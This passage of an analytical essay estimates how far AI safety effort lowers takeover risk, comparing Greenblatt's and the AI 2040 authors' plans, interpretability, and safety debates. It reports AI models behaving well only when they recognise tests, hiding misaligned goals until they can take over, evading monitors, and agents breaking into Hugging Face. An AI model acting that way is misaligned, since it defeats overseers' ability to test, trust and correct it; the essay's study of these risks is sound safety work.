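|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 7.3 points |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 5.3 points |
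| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 3.6 points |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 1.25 points |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |

Improving oversight matters only if the other routes fail, which the pessimist thinks is likely, so the improvement is worth most to the pessimist. A ten-point gain may be harder to achieve, though, if oversight barely works. In the example with five threats, by contrast, a higher p(doom) made each improvement less valuable.

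It also matters which route improves. For the alignment fan, raising the chance that alignment works by ten percentage points would lower p(doom) by 4.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the same increase in the chance of a technical plateau. When any one route is enough for survival, an equal improvement helps most on the route already most likely to work, whereas if several requirements must all be met, it helps most on the weakest one.

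Improving one route can also damage another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If oversight became ten percentage points more likely to succeed but a ban became less likely, p(doom) could rise overall. It would rise for the cultural plateau fan if the chance of a ban fell from 30% to below about 21%, and for the alignment fan if it fell from 20% to below 4%. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing an accident would avoid the harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban. They suggest preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban.

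Small disagreements about each route's chance of success produce large disagreements about p(doom). The strong optimist gives each route nine times the chance the pessimist does, and the pessimist's p(doom) is 6,561 times the optimist's. Someone who gives each route between a 5% and 25% chance should put p(doom) between about 32% and 81% (the paper prints 24% as the lower figure). Cappelen and colleagues think a p(doom) of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Even if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, p(doom) stays below 5% only if alignment and oversight together have at least a 75% chance of doing so in the remaining cases.

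In a footnote, they too suggest that decisions should perhaps be based on p(doom) given a safety strategy, which would include any effect the strategy has on the other routes.

### Telling the structures apart

One way to test whether a safety measure is required is to imagine that it fails completely while everything else works. The measure is a requirement if humanity would not survive, and one of several layers or routes if it would.

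Whether partial safety measures add up often depends on the scale. Within one company, each safeguard may catch failures that the others miss. Across the industry, every company may have to succeed, because one dangerous system could be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose five companies build such systems. Four of them have three independent safeguards each, the fifth has only one, and each safeguard misses 20% of dangerous failures. If each company faces one such failure, the chance that at least one gets through is about 22.5%. Adding a fourth safeguard at each of the four companies lowers this to 20.5%, while adding a second at the fifth company lowers it to 7%.

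Small risks can also add up over time. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years without a failure. In the survival-stories model, oversight is one of four alternative ways to survive, but it may have to succeed repeatedly.

Researchers disagree about whether partial measures add up partly because they imagine different AI systems. Karnofsky's playbook of modest measures makes sense if the first dangerous systems are roughly human-level and different safeguards catch different mistakes. Yudkowsky expects systems far more capable than humans. Such a system could look for a weakness the safeguards share, so its intelligence could make them all fail at once. Yang's experiment can't settle this, because it measured how often safeguards' failures overlap when nothing is searching for a shared weakness.

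People with different p(doom) estimates also disagree about which routes to safety could work. Someone who gives alignment, oversight and a technical plateau almost no chance will see a ban as the only real route, and a ban has its own requirements, such as agreement among the major powers and a way to catch cheating. But people who think all four routes have a fair chance can expect an improvement to any of them to help, even if each has many weaknesses.

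## How much do researchers think better effort would lower the risk?

Ana expects doubling effort to achieve nothing, and Ben expects it to lower the risk by six percentage points. Ana and Ben are invented, but a few researchers have published similar estimates, giving the risk of AI takeover at each of several levels of effort.

### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks five levels of effort by political will, meaning how much governments and AI companies are willing to give up for safety. More political will generally gives developers more lead time to work on safety before competitors catch up.

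| Plan | Who makes the effort | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled rise in AI capabilities |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly uninterested | A limited amount of computing power |
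| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

He puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a forum essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, gives his estimate for Plan D as about 45%. It describes Plan D as roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people at each company are trying to put safety measures in place.

As before, a person's overall risk is the average of these conditional risks, weighted by how likely each plan is. If 10 points of likelihood move from Plan E to Plan A and nothing else changes, the overall risk falls by

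0.10 × (75% − 7%) = 6.8 points

Greenblatt guesses that half of the people alive would die in a takeover, so this would save about 270 million lives in expectation. Moving the same 10 points from Plan E to Plan D would lower the risk by 3 points, and moving them from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by 3.8.

Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of staff and leaders at AI companies. His reasoning depends on how likely each plan is. Making a plan safer lowers the overall risk by the fall in risk under that plan multiplied by the chance that the plan happens. In 2026 Greenblatt put the chance of Plan D at 28%, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). With a 45% risk under that plan, Plan D accounts for 0.28 × 45% = 12.6 points of his overall risk. None of his co-authors on that project gave Plan A more than a 15%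 chance, and even at 15%, with a 7% risk, it would account for only about one point. Cutting the risk under Plan D by a third would lower the overall risk by 4.2 points, four times as much as making Plan A perfectly safe. Company staff can also start on this today, without waiting for a treaty.

The head of CeSIA objects that this framework treats political will as fixed, when people could work to increase it. By Greenblatt's 2025 estimates, making Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points, while reducing the risk under Plan D by one point lowers it by 0.28. But Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A from 7% to about 19%, because the lower figure requires a nearly ideal version of the plan. With the new estimate, the shift from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by only 0.26 points, slightly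 less than the reduction from making Plan D safer.

Because the two options are so close, the choice depends on which is easier. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that advocacy is the neglected one, because US work on AI governance employs about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The author acknowledges having a stake in this, since CeSIA does this sort of advocacy. The author also expects a single 30-minute meeting with a minister's chief of staff to change almost nothing. That makes political work look slow, but it doesn't show that improving Plan D is quicker.

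### A plan with a 28% risk of takeover

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a US research nonprofit, published *AI 2040*, a much more detailed account of Plan A. *AI 2040* calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of" and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the US and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

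Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, report that the authors give Plan A "or something like it" a 5–20% chance of happening. Hamamoto gives a range of 3–15%, taken from a supplement to the scenario. The first range may be higher because it also covers plans similar to Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. The authors' estimates of takeover under Plan A are higher, at 19–30%. Kokotajlo may have been leaving out takeovers that many people survive, or thinking of a better version of the plan.

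Eli Lifland, another author, wrote the supplement, which compares Plan A with the alternatives. The risks and timings in the table are his median estimates and assume that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds from five authors.

| Plan | Years from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Risk of takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
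|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a verified international slowdown | 6 | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: the US sabotages China's AI program and spends the lead on safety | 2 to 3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation buys some time | 1.5 | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 1 | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

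Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The takeover column leaves out war, which the authors consider a serious danger under Plans B and D.

All five authors think Plan D is the most likely. The midpoints of their ranges add up to 89.5%, and the remainder covers other outcomes, such as an indefinite halt. Weighting Lifland's risks by these midpoints gives

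(9 × 28% + 11.5 × 50% + 16.5 × 55% + 15 × 60% + 37.5 × 75%) / 89.5 ≈ 61%

This figure combines one person's estimates of the risk under each plan with five people's odds for each plan, so it illustrates the method and is nobody's actual p(doom). Moving 10 percentage points of likelihood from Plan D to Plan A would lower the figure by about five points, and moving them to Plan C instead would lower it by nearly two.

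The estimates assume only that governments attempt Plan A, so the 28% should include cases where the deal falls apart. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, considers this the biggest danger. He points out that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, while Plan A needs an agreement that holds from 2029 to 2040.

Lifland thinks more effort would also make the futures without a takeover better. Assuming that no future with a takeover is great, Lifland's estimates imply that about 40% of the futures without one are great under Plan D, compared with 58% under Plan A. One reason is that a race could give a single CEO or president control of an aligned superintelligence, and that person would be tempted to become a dictator.

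### Where the curve is steep

Lifland's estimates imply that the success curve rises even at low levels of effort. Going from Plan D to Plan C lowers the risk by 15 points, although it delays dangerous systems by only about a month. Going from Plan B to Plan A lowers it by 22 points but takes three or four more years. An extra month of research can't account for 15 points by itself, so Lifland presumably expects a company that gives up part of its lead to be more careful in other ways too. If he is right, the first steps away from a race lower the risk most for each month of delay, and partial progress is most valuable where the effort is weakest.

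The supplement also makes a rough comparison with Ben possible. Lifland expects 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D and one million under Plan A. That is 5,000 times as much, or 12.3 doublings, and the chance of avoiding takeover rises by 47 points, so

47 / 12.3 ≈ 3.8 points per doubling

Lifland therefore expects less from a doubling than Ben, who expects six points. At Lifland's average rate, 10% more safety research would lower the risk by about half a point, which many people would find disappointing for so much work. Research alone may lower it by even less, because Plan A also brings more time, more transparency and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. But Lifland's curve is steep at the start, so the first of the 12 doublings would lower the risk by more than the average.

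People who think the risk is higher don't necessarily expect effort to achieve less. Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover under Plan D at 90%, and Greenblatt puts it at 45%. Under Plan A, all the estimates are between 19% and 30%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would lower the risk by 26 points on Greenblatt's estimates and by 60 to 71 points on Kokotajlo's. In log odds, the reduction is 1.8 bits for Greenblatt and at least 4.4 for Kokotajlo, so they disagree about how much the effort would achieve as well as about the starting point. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic about the current situation and has much more reason to want a treaty.

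They also disagree about where more effort would lower the risk most. For the scenario's short story about Plan C, Greenblatt put the odds of takeover at about 20%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, and Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo at roughly 70%. Greenblatt's estimate is almost the same as his 19% for Plan A. He seems to think that a leading company that takes safety seriously could remove nearly as much risk as a treaty, which would help explain why he wants people to work on Plans C and D. By Kokotajlo's estimates, at least two thirds of the benefit comes from going beyond Plan C to Plan A.

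This comparison is loose because the Plan C figures are for one particular story, while the other figures cover the various ways a plan might turn out. Lifland gives about 50% for the story and 60% for Plan C in general, so estimates for the two can differ by as much as ten points. That is too little to explain the 50-point gap between Kokotajlo and Greenblatt on Plan C.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes Greenblatt as saying that Plan A is fairly robust to partial or poor implementation. Greenblatt thinks strong transparency and verification would help a lot by themselves, and that a bad version of the plan could develop into a better one. His revision of the risk under Plan A from 7% to 19% suggests that the quality of implementation matters, but 19% is still less than half the risk he expects under Plan D.

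### The view that the curve is nearly flat

Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts it would work. He expects people who work on alignment with the help of AI systems to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen and would push ahead. He and Yudkowsky recommend a halt in their book for similar reasons.

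On this view, more care and more lead time change the risk very little if people then build superintelligence with present methods. Soares doesn't give figures, but someone with a similar view did in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, putting the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98% if AI research continues in roughly its present form. If someone discovered a very efficient algorithm for superintelligence and only the US and Chinese governments had it, the commenter would still put the chance of extinction within three years at 95%. These figures show that the commenter expects little from restrictions that allow research to continue, but the difference between them doesn't measure the value of secrecy because they are for different outcomes. The commenter also admitted to only skimming the scenario.

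One reason to expect a flat curve is that the problem may be too hard for the time available. Another participant in the discussion suggested that humanity could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the problem would then require far more effort than ten more years could bring. This participant wanted a much longer delay so that people could first raise human intelligence. Someone who had helped write the scenario replied that a large increase across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years, and that a few enhanced people might race to superintelligence faster.

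Mistakes may also go unnoticed. More time helps researchers if they can tell good answers from bad ones, but if they and their AI assistants make the same mistake, they can spend ten years becoming more confident in it. This is the correlated failure from the previous section, applied to research instead of safeguards. *AI 2040* doesn't have a complete answer. In the Alignment Forum discussion of it, one author said AI systems might become philosophically competent enough to solve the remaining problems, but conceded that this may be very difficult and won't necessarily happen by default. The author also wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

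Lead time could also disappear if, as the commenter with the 98% estimate worries, researchers publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Controlling large data centers would then not be enough. A defender of the plan replied that it includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Another participant guessed that about 90% of this progress depends on large-scale computing anyway, and called this an important point of disagreement.

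The best evidence for a steeper curve is that companies aren't doing many things researchers already know how to do. *The current bottleneck is political will* quotes Shlegeris, who says that five years ago he thought the problem needed fundamental new insights. He now thinks that about 40 known measures, none of which seem very hard, would probably remove most of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will carry out. The essay also cites ratings by the group SaferAI, in which the best company scores 35% and a company that adopted every best practice in the industry would score 59%. These scores show that companies could do much more before they run out of known measures. They aren't probabilities of survival, though, and Soares could reply that practices for present systems will fail on superhuman ones.

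Even someone who leans towards Soares's view should expect a good deal from better effort. Suppose a person gives a 70% chance that the curve is completely flat and a 30% chance that Lifland is right about the gap between Plans D and A. The expected gain from switching plans is

0.3 × 47 = 14.1 points

The person would have to be almost certain that the curve is flat to consider such a change nearly worthless. Before Plan A was published, someone working on it argued similarly that only a very strong version of the claim that current alignment plans are doomed would justify giving up on it. This argument doesn't show that Plan A is better than a halt, and the AI Futures Project itself says a halt might be better.

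Plan A could also help if the curve is flat. Soares thinks it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to stop, and that a halt "has a shot." He imagines an especially competent and lucky humanity noticing the warning signs and changing course. If, to use invented figures, Plan A had a 20% chance of leading to a halt and the halt worked half the time, it would add ten percentage points to the chance of survival even if its alignment research achieved nothing. People who share his view therefore have a reason to support measures that they expect to fall short of their stated goals.

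### Checking the estimates

Greenblatt's 2025 post and *AI 2040* are not independent sources. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a forum discussion, lists Greenblatt as one of the scenario's six authors, along with Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland and Kokotajlo. Both sources give 45% for Plan D, but this shows only that Greenblatt hasn't changed his mind. The authors' rough agreement about Plan A is also weak evidence, because they designed the plan together and probably would not have spent a year on it if they had thought it hopeless.

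The estimates can also change quickly. Greenblatt's risk estimate for Plan A rose from 7% to 19% within about nine months, which cut the benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A by almost a third. He may have changed how he imagined governments would carry out the plan, in which case the label "Plan A" is too vague for the figures to be precise.

Some of these researchers have good records as forecasters. Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a forecasting contest about AI in 2025. That is a reason to trust his judgment of how fast AI will progress over a year. It is much weaker evidence that he can judge how a ten-year treaty would affect the chance of takeover, since nobody has scored a forecast like that.

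The AI Futures team wanted a broader range of opinions. It was attempting a survey on how the chance of alignment success depends on years of lead time, according to the person who argued that only extreme pessimism would justify giving up Plan A. The survey would trace the success curve directly, but Hamamoto's account of the group's work up to October 2026 doesn't mention any results. The team meant to ask the thinkers it most respected, who could easily share its assumptions. The answers would be more useful if they included Soares, people with very low estimates, and researchers who had no part in the plan. Respondents would also need the same description of what happens during the extra years, or they would be estimating different curves.

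Experiments could test some of the beliefs behind the curves. Researchers could plant hidden flaws in existing models and give teams a week, a month or a year to find them with AI assistance. If the teams with more time found many more flaws, that would count against Soares's expectation that people working with AI settle on wrong answers. If they only became more confident in the same mistakes, that would support him. Neither result would settle what happens with superhuman systems, which might hide their flaws deliberately. Either result would still be better evidence than more personal estimates, particularly if researchers repeated the test on each new generation of models and the benefit of extra time followed a regular trend.

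We will be able to check the estimated odds of each plan sooner than the estimated risk under it. Since July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, which may make some version of Plan A more likely than estimated. But the scenario assumes a deal in 2029 and, if nobody intervenes, the full automation of AI research in 2030. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that AI will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028, before the deal would begin.

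## Is an imperfect safety technique better than none?

Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI model's behavior by studying the numbers it computes as it answers a question. The most ambitious of them hoped to reverse-engineer whole models so that developers could check a system's goals directly, even if it was good at telling people what they wanted to hear. Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once shared this hope. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of interpretability "probably dead." He still works in the field because he thinks a technique can be worth having even if nobody can fully rely on it.

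### A technique with known gaps

A common argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI system can fake what it says much more easily than its internal processes. Nanda used to accept this argument, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) he objects that it holds tests of outward behavior to a strict standard that it doesn't apply to interpretability. Researchers may find a mechanism for deception inside a model, but if they find none, they can't easily show that they didn't miss one. One commenter on the post knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed.

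Nanda concludes that no current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, tentatively defining "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He would still invest in interpretability for two reasons. It can catch failures that other checks miss, so it helps as one layer among several. It can also help with systems that are powerful enough to be dangerous but not yet superintelligent, and he thinks this alone would justify the investment.

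For those systems, he would probably start with something simpler, such as monitoring the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. An AI control researcher, who designs safeguards that should work even if a system is trying to evade them, mostly agreed with the post but expected future models to reason in ways that people can't read. That researcher's group therefore plans as if chain-of-thought monitoring will be unavailable.

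In December 2025, Nanda's team explained its new approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures progress with proxy tasks, tests on today's models that stand in for a goal for future ones. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into more readable pieces. It kept reducing their approximation error without knowing how a lower error would help. When the team tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, the tool revealed some unexpected features of models but often did no better than simpler methods.

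The team's main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, misaligned behavior reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

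The 8% doesn't measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the tests were contrived. The subtraction also only partly removed the model's awareness of them, and it could conceivably have caused some of the bad behavior itself, although Google DeepMind doubts this. But Anthropic learned that it couldn't trust the 0%, even though it didn't understand most of what was going on inside the model.

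### The disagreement between Ngo and Shah

In the comments on the post, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, criticized a "marginalist mindset" in AI safety. His examples included tests for dangerous capabilities, Kokotajlo's scenarios, Hubinger's models of misalignment, alarming demonstrations and California's SB-1047 bill. He thought much of the field was in effect trying to write a persuasive memo to politicians. Pragmatic interpretability seemed more principled to him but a step in the same direction, and he wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up."

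Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on existential risk from AI, replied that some people believe incremental methods can reduce the risk a lot. In his view, the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. He thinks monitoring chains of thought, AI control and several similar methods could each make the difference between catastrophe and survival, though people might not know this beforehand.

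Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because he had used it for two different complaints. One was about work that mainly aims at political results and no longer tries to make models more aligned. The other was about engineering that tries to make models more aligned without first finding the underlying principles. He wants more science, by which he means work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognize in advance. He argued that people have to attempt something principled if they want their contribution to be "robustly positive," though he denied that everyone will die without a fundamental theory of intelligence. He put only interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) in this category. He couldn't tell whether evaluations, training on human feedback and almost all governance work help,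 do harm or make no difference on average.

Shah doesn't think incremental work is reliable either. He would accept at least a 10% chance that any given part of the field, or even the whole field, makes things worse. The two men differ over the average effect. Suppose a measure will change the risk by two percentage points in one direction or the other, and q is the probability that it helps. The expected reduction in risk is

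2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2 points

On average, the measure lowers the risk by 1.6 points if q is 90% and doesn't change it if q is 50%. P(doom) does not appear in this calculation. Shah thinks engineering as a whole is clearly worthwhile, but he understood Ngo to be treating its expected benefit as zero.

Shah was surprised to learn that Ngo's p(doom) is below 50%. Shah believes that success in complex situations follows a logistic curve, and that many things should help in the middle of the curve. He could think of a few exceptions, which he called "kinda exotic." There might be a 70% chance that things will almost certainly go well and a 30% chance that they will almost certainly go badly, which is Ana's view with more optimistic numbers. People might also be unable to tell improvements from setbacks, or the world might have enough time to do the necessary science later.

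Ngo's view is close to the second exception, so it is unusual but consistent. Shah's argument also gives less support than he suggests for linking doubts about engineering with a high p(doom). The logistic curve is symmetrical, so if Ngo should expect engineering to help at a p(doom) of 30%, someone with a p(doom) of 70% should too.

| | Expects incremental work to lower the risk | Doubts that it does |
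|---|---|---|
| P(doom) of 50% or more | Kokotajlo | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| P(doom) below 50% | Nanda and Shlegeris | Ngo |

Ngo agreed that his combination of views is rare. He could think of only one person, Kokotajlo, who disagrees with him on both questions. According to Ngo, Kokotajlo has said that replacing the CEO of one AI company could change his p(doom) by more than ten percentage points. Kokotajlo's place in the table is debatable because he told Ngo that his plans are ambitious attempts to solve nearly all the problems at once, but he certainly thinks effort can change the risk. Lifland may belong in the same cell, since he expects even a partial step away from a race to lower a high risk substantially. If p(doom) determined the value of incremental work, two of the four cells would be empty.

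*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes Google DeepMind's approach more specifically, arguing that if interpretability always has to beat methods that need fewer resources on some task, the research that survives may not be the research that produced understanding. Ngo made a similar point about Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

A Google DeepMind team answers that finding out what is going on inside a model can itself be the task. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The team also wants some people to keep doing basic science, but it thinks researchers choose it more often than its value justifies. The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supports using tasks, since it learned little while it measured only approximation error.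 That experience doesn't show that theory is hopeless, and the team says it can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time.

### Does partial alignment earn any credit?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect engineering to fail when it matters most because developers would be unable to learn from that failure. When a rocket explodes, engineers usually look for the fault and build another one. AI developers can do the same as long as their systems are too weak to take over. The first system that could take over has to be aligned well enough already, because if it weren't, nobody would be in a position to fix it. It would also be the first system with the option of taking over, so its good behavior in earlier tests might not last. On this view, a technique that gets most of the way to alignment is worth no more than one that achieves nothing.

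Some people put this in terms of "nines" of reliability. One forum user claimed that no existing technique comes close to 99.9% safety (three nines) and that humanity would need about thirteen nines to survive more than a few years of superintelligence. As an invented example, imagine a system that faces a million decisions, each of which would be catastrophic if it went wrong. If the failures are independent, the chance that it makes all of them safely is

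(1 − failure rate)^1,000,000

| Failure rate per decision | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% |

The first two tenfold improvements would look impressive in a laboratory, but they add almost nothing to the chance of survival. The third adds 37 percentage points. Someone who judges each improvement by itself would give up before reaching the third. The first two may still be worthwhile if they make the third possible.

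The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. As another forum user replied, a system might be aligned well enough not to want humans to go extinct. Such a system would not have a one in a thousand chance of trying to kill everyone at each decision. It might still make ordinary mistakes, but other safeguards could catch many of those. Whether the system has roughly the right goals then matters more than how many nines of reliability it has.

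The main reply to the first-attempt argument is that work on weaker systems carries over. Google DeepMind thinks that if dangerous AI arrives soon, the first such systems will probably resemble today's language models. Methods that work on current models would then be the best available guide to what will work on dangerous ones. The team admits that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector might score very well on a benchmark by catching models that explicitly think "I should lie now," but still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

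Weaker systems could also help with the research. If AI progress is fairly gradual, people will get transformative systems before overwhelmingly superhuman ones, and can use the earlier systems to work on aligning the later ones. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Shah compares this to hiring. An employer wants competent staff, including people more competent than the employer, but may get work that looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it. He thinks the danger is greater with AI but that the same general attitude is appropriate.

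Kokotajlo makes a similar argument, although he is far more pessimistic. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he doubts that humans alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could solve it in a few years. If so, a technique that works on human-level AI but fails on superintelligence would be very valuable, because it would make those researchers trustworthy.

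People would still need to know that a technique had worked. In the same interview, recorded in July 2026, Rodriguez mentioned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, earlier that month. She expected OpenAI to learn from the incident and asked why developers couldn't keep fixing problems as they appear. Kokotajlo answered that some failures may become apparent only when it is too late. A misaligned system that understands its situation might hide its goals until it no longer needs to. Developers would then lack the quick feedback that makes trial and error work.

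Training a model to show no signs of deception may not prevent it from deceiving people. If a system's goals differ from its developers', deceiving them would help it, and any sufficiently capable system could notice this. It could then deceive them using ordinary skills, such as planning and predicting how people will react, even if training had removed every pattern that looked deceptive. A long list of fixed failures is therefore weak evidence about the failures nobody has seen.

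Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment fell to zero partly because the model had learned to recognize the tests, and Anthropic's rough method revealed some of what the tests had missed. Kokotajlo's objection is a good reason not to rely on correcting visible behavior and to want more tools that expose hidden behavior, even if they expose only some of it. These tools would have to keep working on systems that have information about them and may try to evade them, and nobody has shown that they can.

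### Solving the problems that delay deployment

A technique can work as intended and still raise the risk if it changes what other people do. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, gives one version of this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow deployment until it looks solved. One example is a model that would help terrorists make a biological weapon. Illegible problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may deploy a system without solving them. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he lists several, such as whether AI systems are good enough at philosophy to help with safety research.

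Solving a legible safety problem, meaning one that leaders understand and would delay deployment to solve, can bring deployment forward and leave less time for illegible ones. Wei Dai concludes that such work has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. After that, solving it can also become harmful if other illegible problems remain.

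The argument depends heavily on whether leaders would wait. For illustration, suppose a legible problem has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if unsolved at deployment. A separate, illegible problem has a 40% chance of causing one if deployment happens now, but only 20% after ten more years of research. Suppose also that other people will solve the legible problem within those ten years.

| What leaders do while the legible problem is open | Risk if nobody solves it now | Risk if someone solves it now | Effect of solving it now |
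|---|---|---|---|
| Wait ten years | 20% | 40% | 20 points worse |
| Deploy anyway | 58% | 40% | 18 points better |

With these figures, solving the problem now does harm if the chance that leaders would wait is above about 47%. Several commenters on the post doubted that leaders would wait. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler." Another argued that Anthropic would release a model on the same date even if the document describing its intended character were worse.

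Wei Dai answered that his argument still applies to safety problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment." This claim is easier to defend but covers much less safety work. It also means that the same technique could help at a reckless company and do harm at a cautious one.

Even problems that would delay deployment may be worth working on. One commenter argued that problems are often easiest to solve once they are legible, because researchers can then reproduce them in experiments, so the best time to work on them might be shortly before AI becomes dangerous. Work that fails to solve a legible problem can also be useful. If attackers keep defeating every defense that researchers invent, policymakers have a reason to be more careful.

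John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, distrusted any argument that people should avoid a good change because others will react badly to it. He suggested the standard reply that "good things are good," though he did not fully endorse it. Wei Dai pointed out that safety advocates use the same kind of argument against making AI more capable, since a more capable system also does no damage until someone deploys it or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought the cases were different because capabilities research builds the dangerous thing directly. This seems right for most capabilities research. But if someone knows that a cautious company is waiting for one particular fix, the company's reaction is a predictable effect of the fix and should count.

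The argument also raises a difficulty for MIRI's campaign for a halt. Wei Dai thinks MIRI focuses too much on takeover by misaligned AI. If someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public might see no further reason for a halt, even if other serious problems remained.

### Safety methods that improve the product

Safety research can also speed up AI development more directly. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped develop as a step towards aligning more capable systems. It also helped turn models that only continued a piece of text into assistants people would pay for, like ChatGPT. Safety researchers have argued for years about whether the technique's benefit to alignment justified the extra commercial interest.

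Wei Dai summarizes Christiano's defense as the claim that researchers may need to align current models to gain the knowledge and skills for aligning much more capable ones. Wei Dai questions how strong this connection is and asks whether people could work on some even less legible problem instead. Wentworth argues that feedback training made the less visible problems worse, which concerns him more than the lost time. He doesn't explain how, but one likely way is that rewarding answers people like can teach a model to seem helpful and honest when it isn't.

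Ben's figures give a sense of how large the benefit of such a method would have to be. A method that shortened the remaining time by a tenth would cost about 100 of the 1,000 researcher-years he expects, and his risk would rise by

log₁₀(1,000/900) / 5 ≈ 0.9 points

By his estimates, the method is worth developing if it contributes more to safety than those 100 researcher-years would have. That is hard for a minor improvement but not for a method that later work depends on. The comparison leaves out any harm of the kind Wentworth describes.

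Being too careful about spillover also has downsides. One commenter on Wei Dai's post said that fear of advancing capabilities had scared researchers away from new, concrete ideas about alignment, and thought this had slowed safety research more than it had slowed AI. Another commenter guessed the opposite but conceded that the question would be hard to study without bias. Companies already use feedback training routinely, so one researcher who refuses to work on it will hardly slow them down. Spillover is a bigger worry for methods that companies have not yet adopted, particularly if the safety benefit is small and the commercial benefit is large.

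### False assurance

An unreliable test can lead a company to deploy a system that it would otherwise have held back. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new system is deceptive, and that a test misses 40% of deceptive systems but never raises a false alarm. If the system passes, the chance that it is deceptive is

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

A company that considered a 30% chance of deception too dangerous might accept 15%. If it deploys every system that passes the test and no others, it has a 12% chance of deploying a deceptive one. The test lowers that chance from 30% if the company would have deployed without a test, but raises it from zero if the company would have waited.

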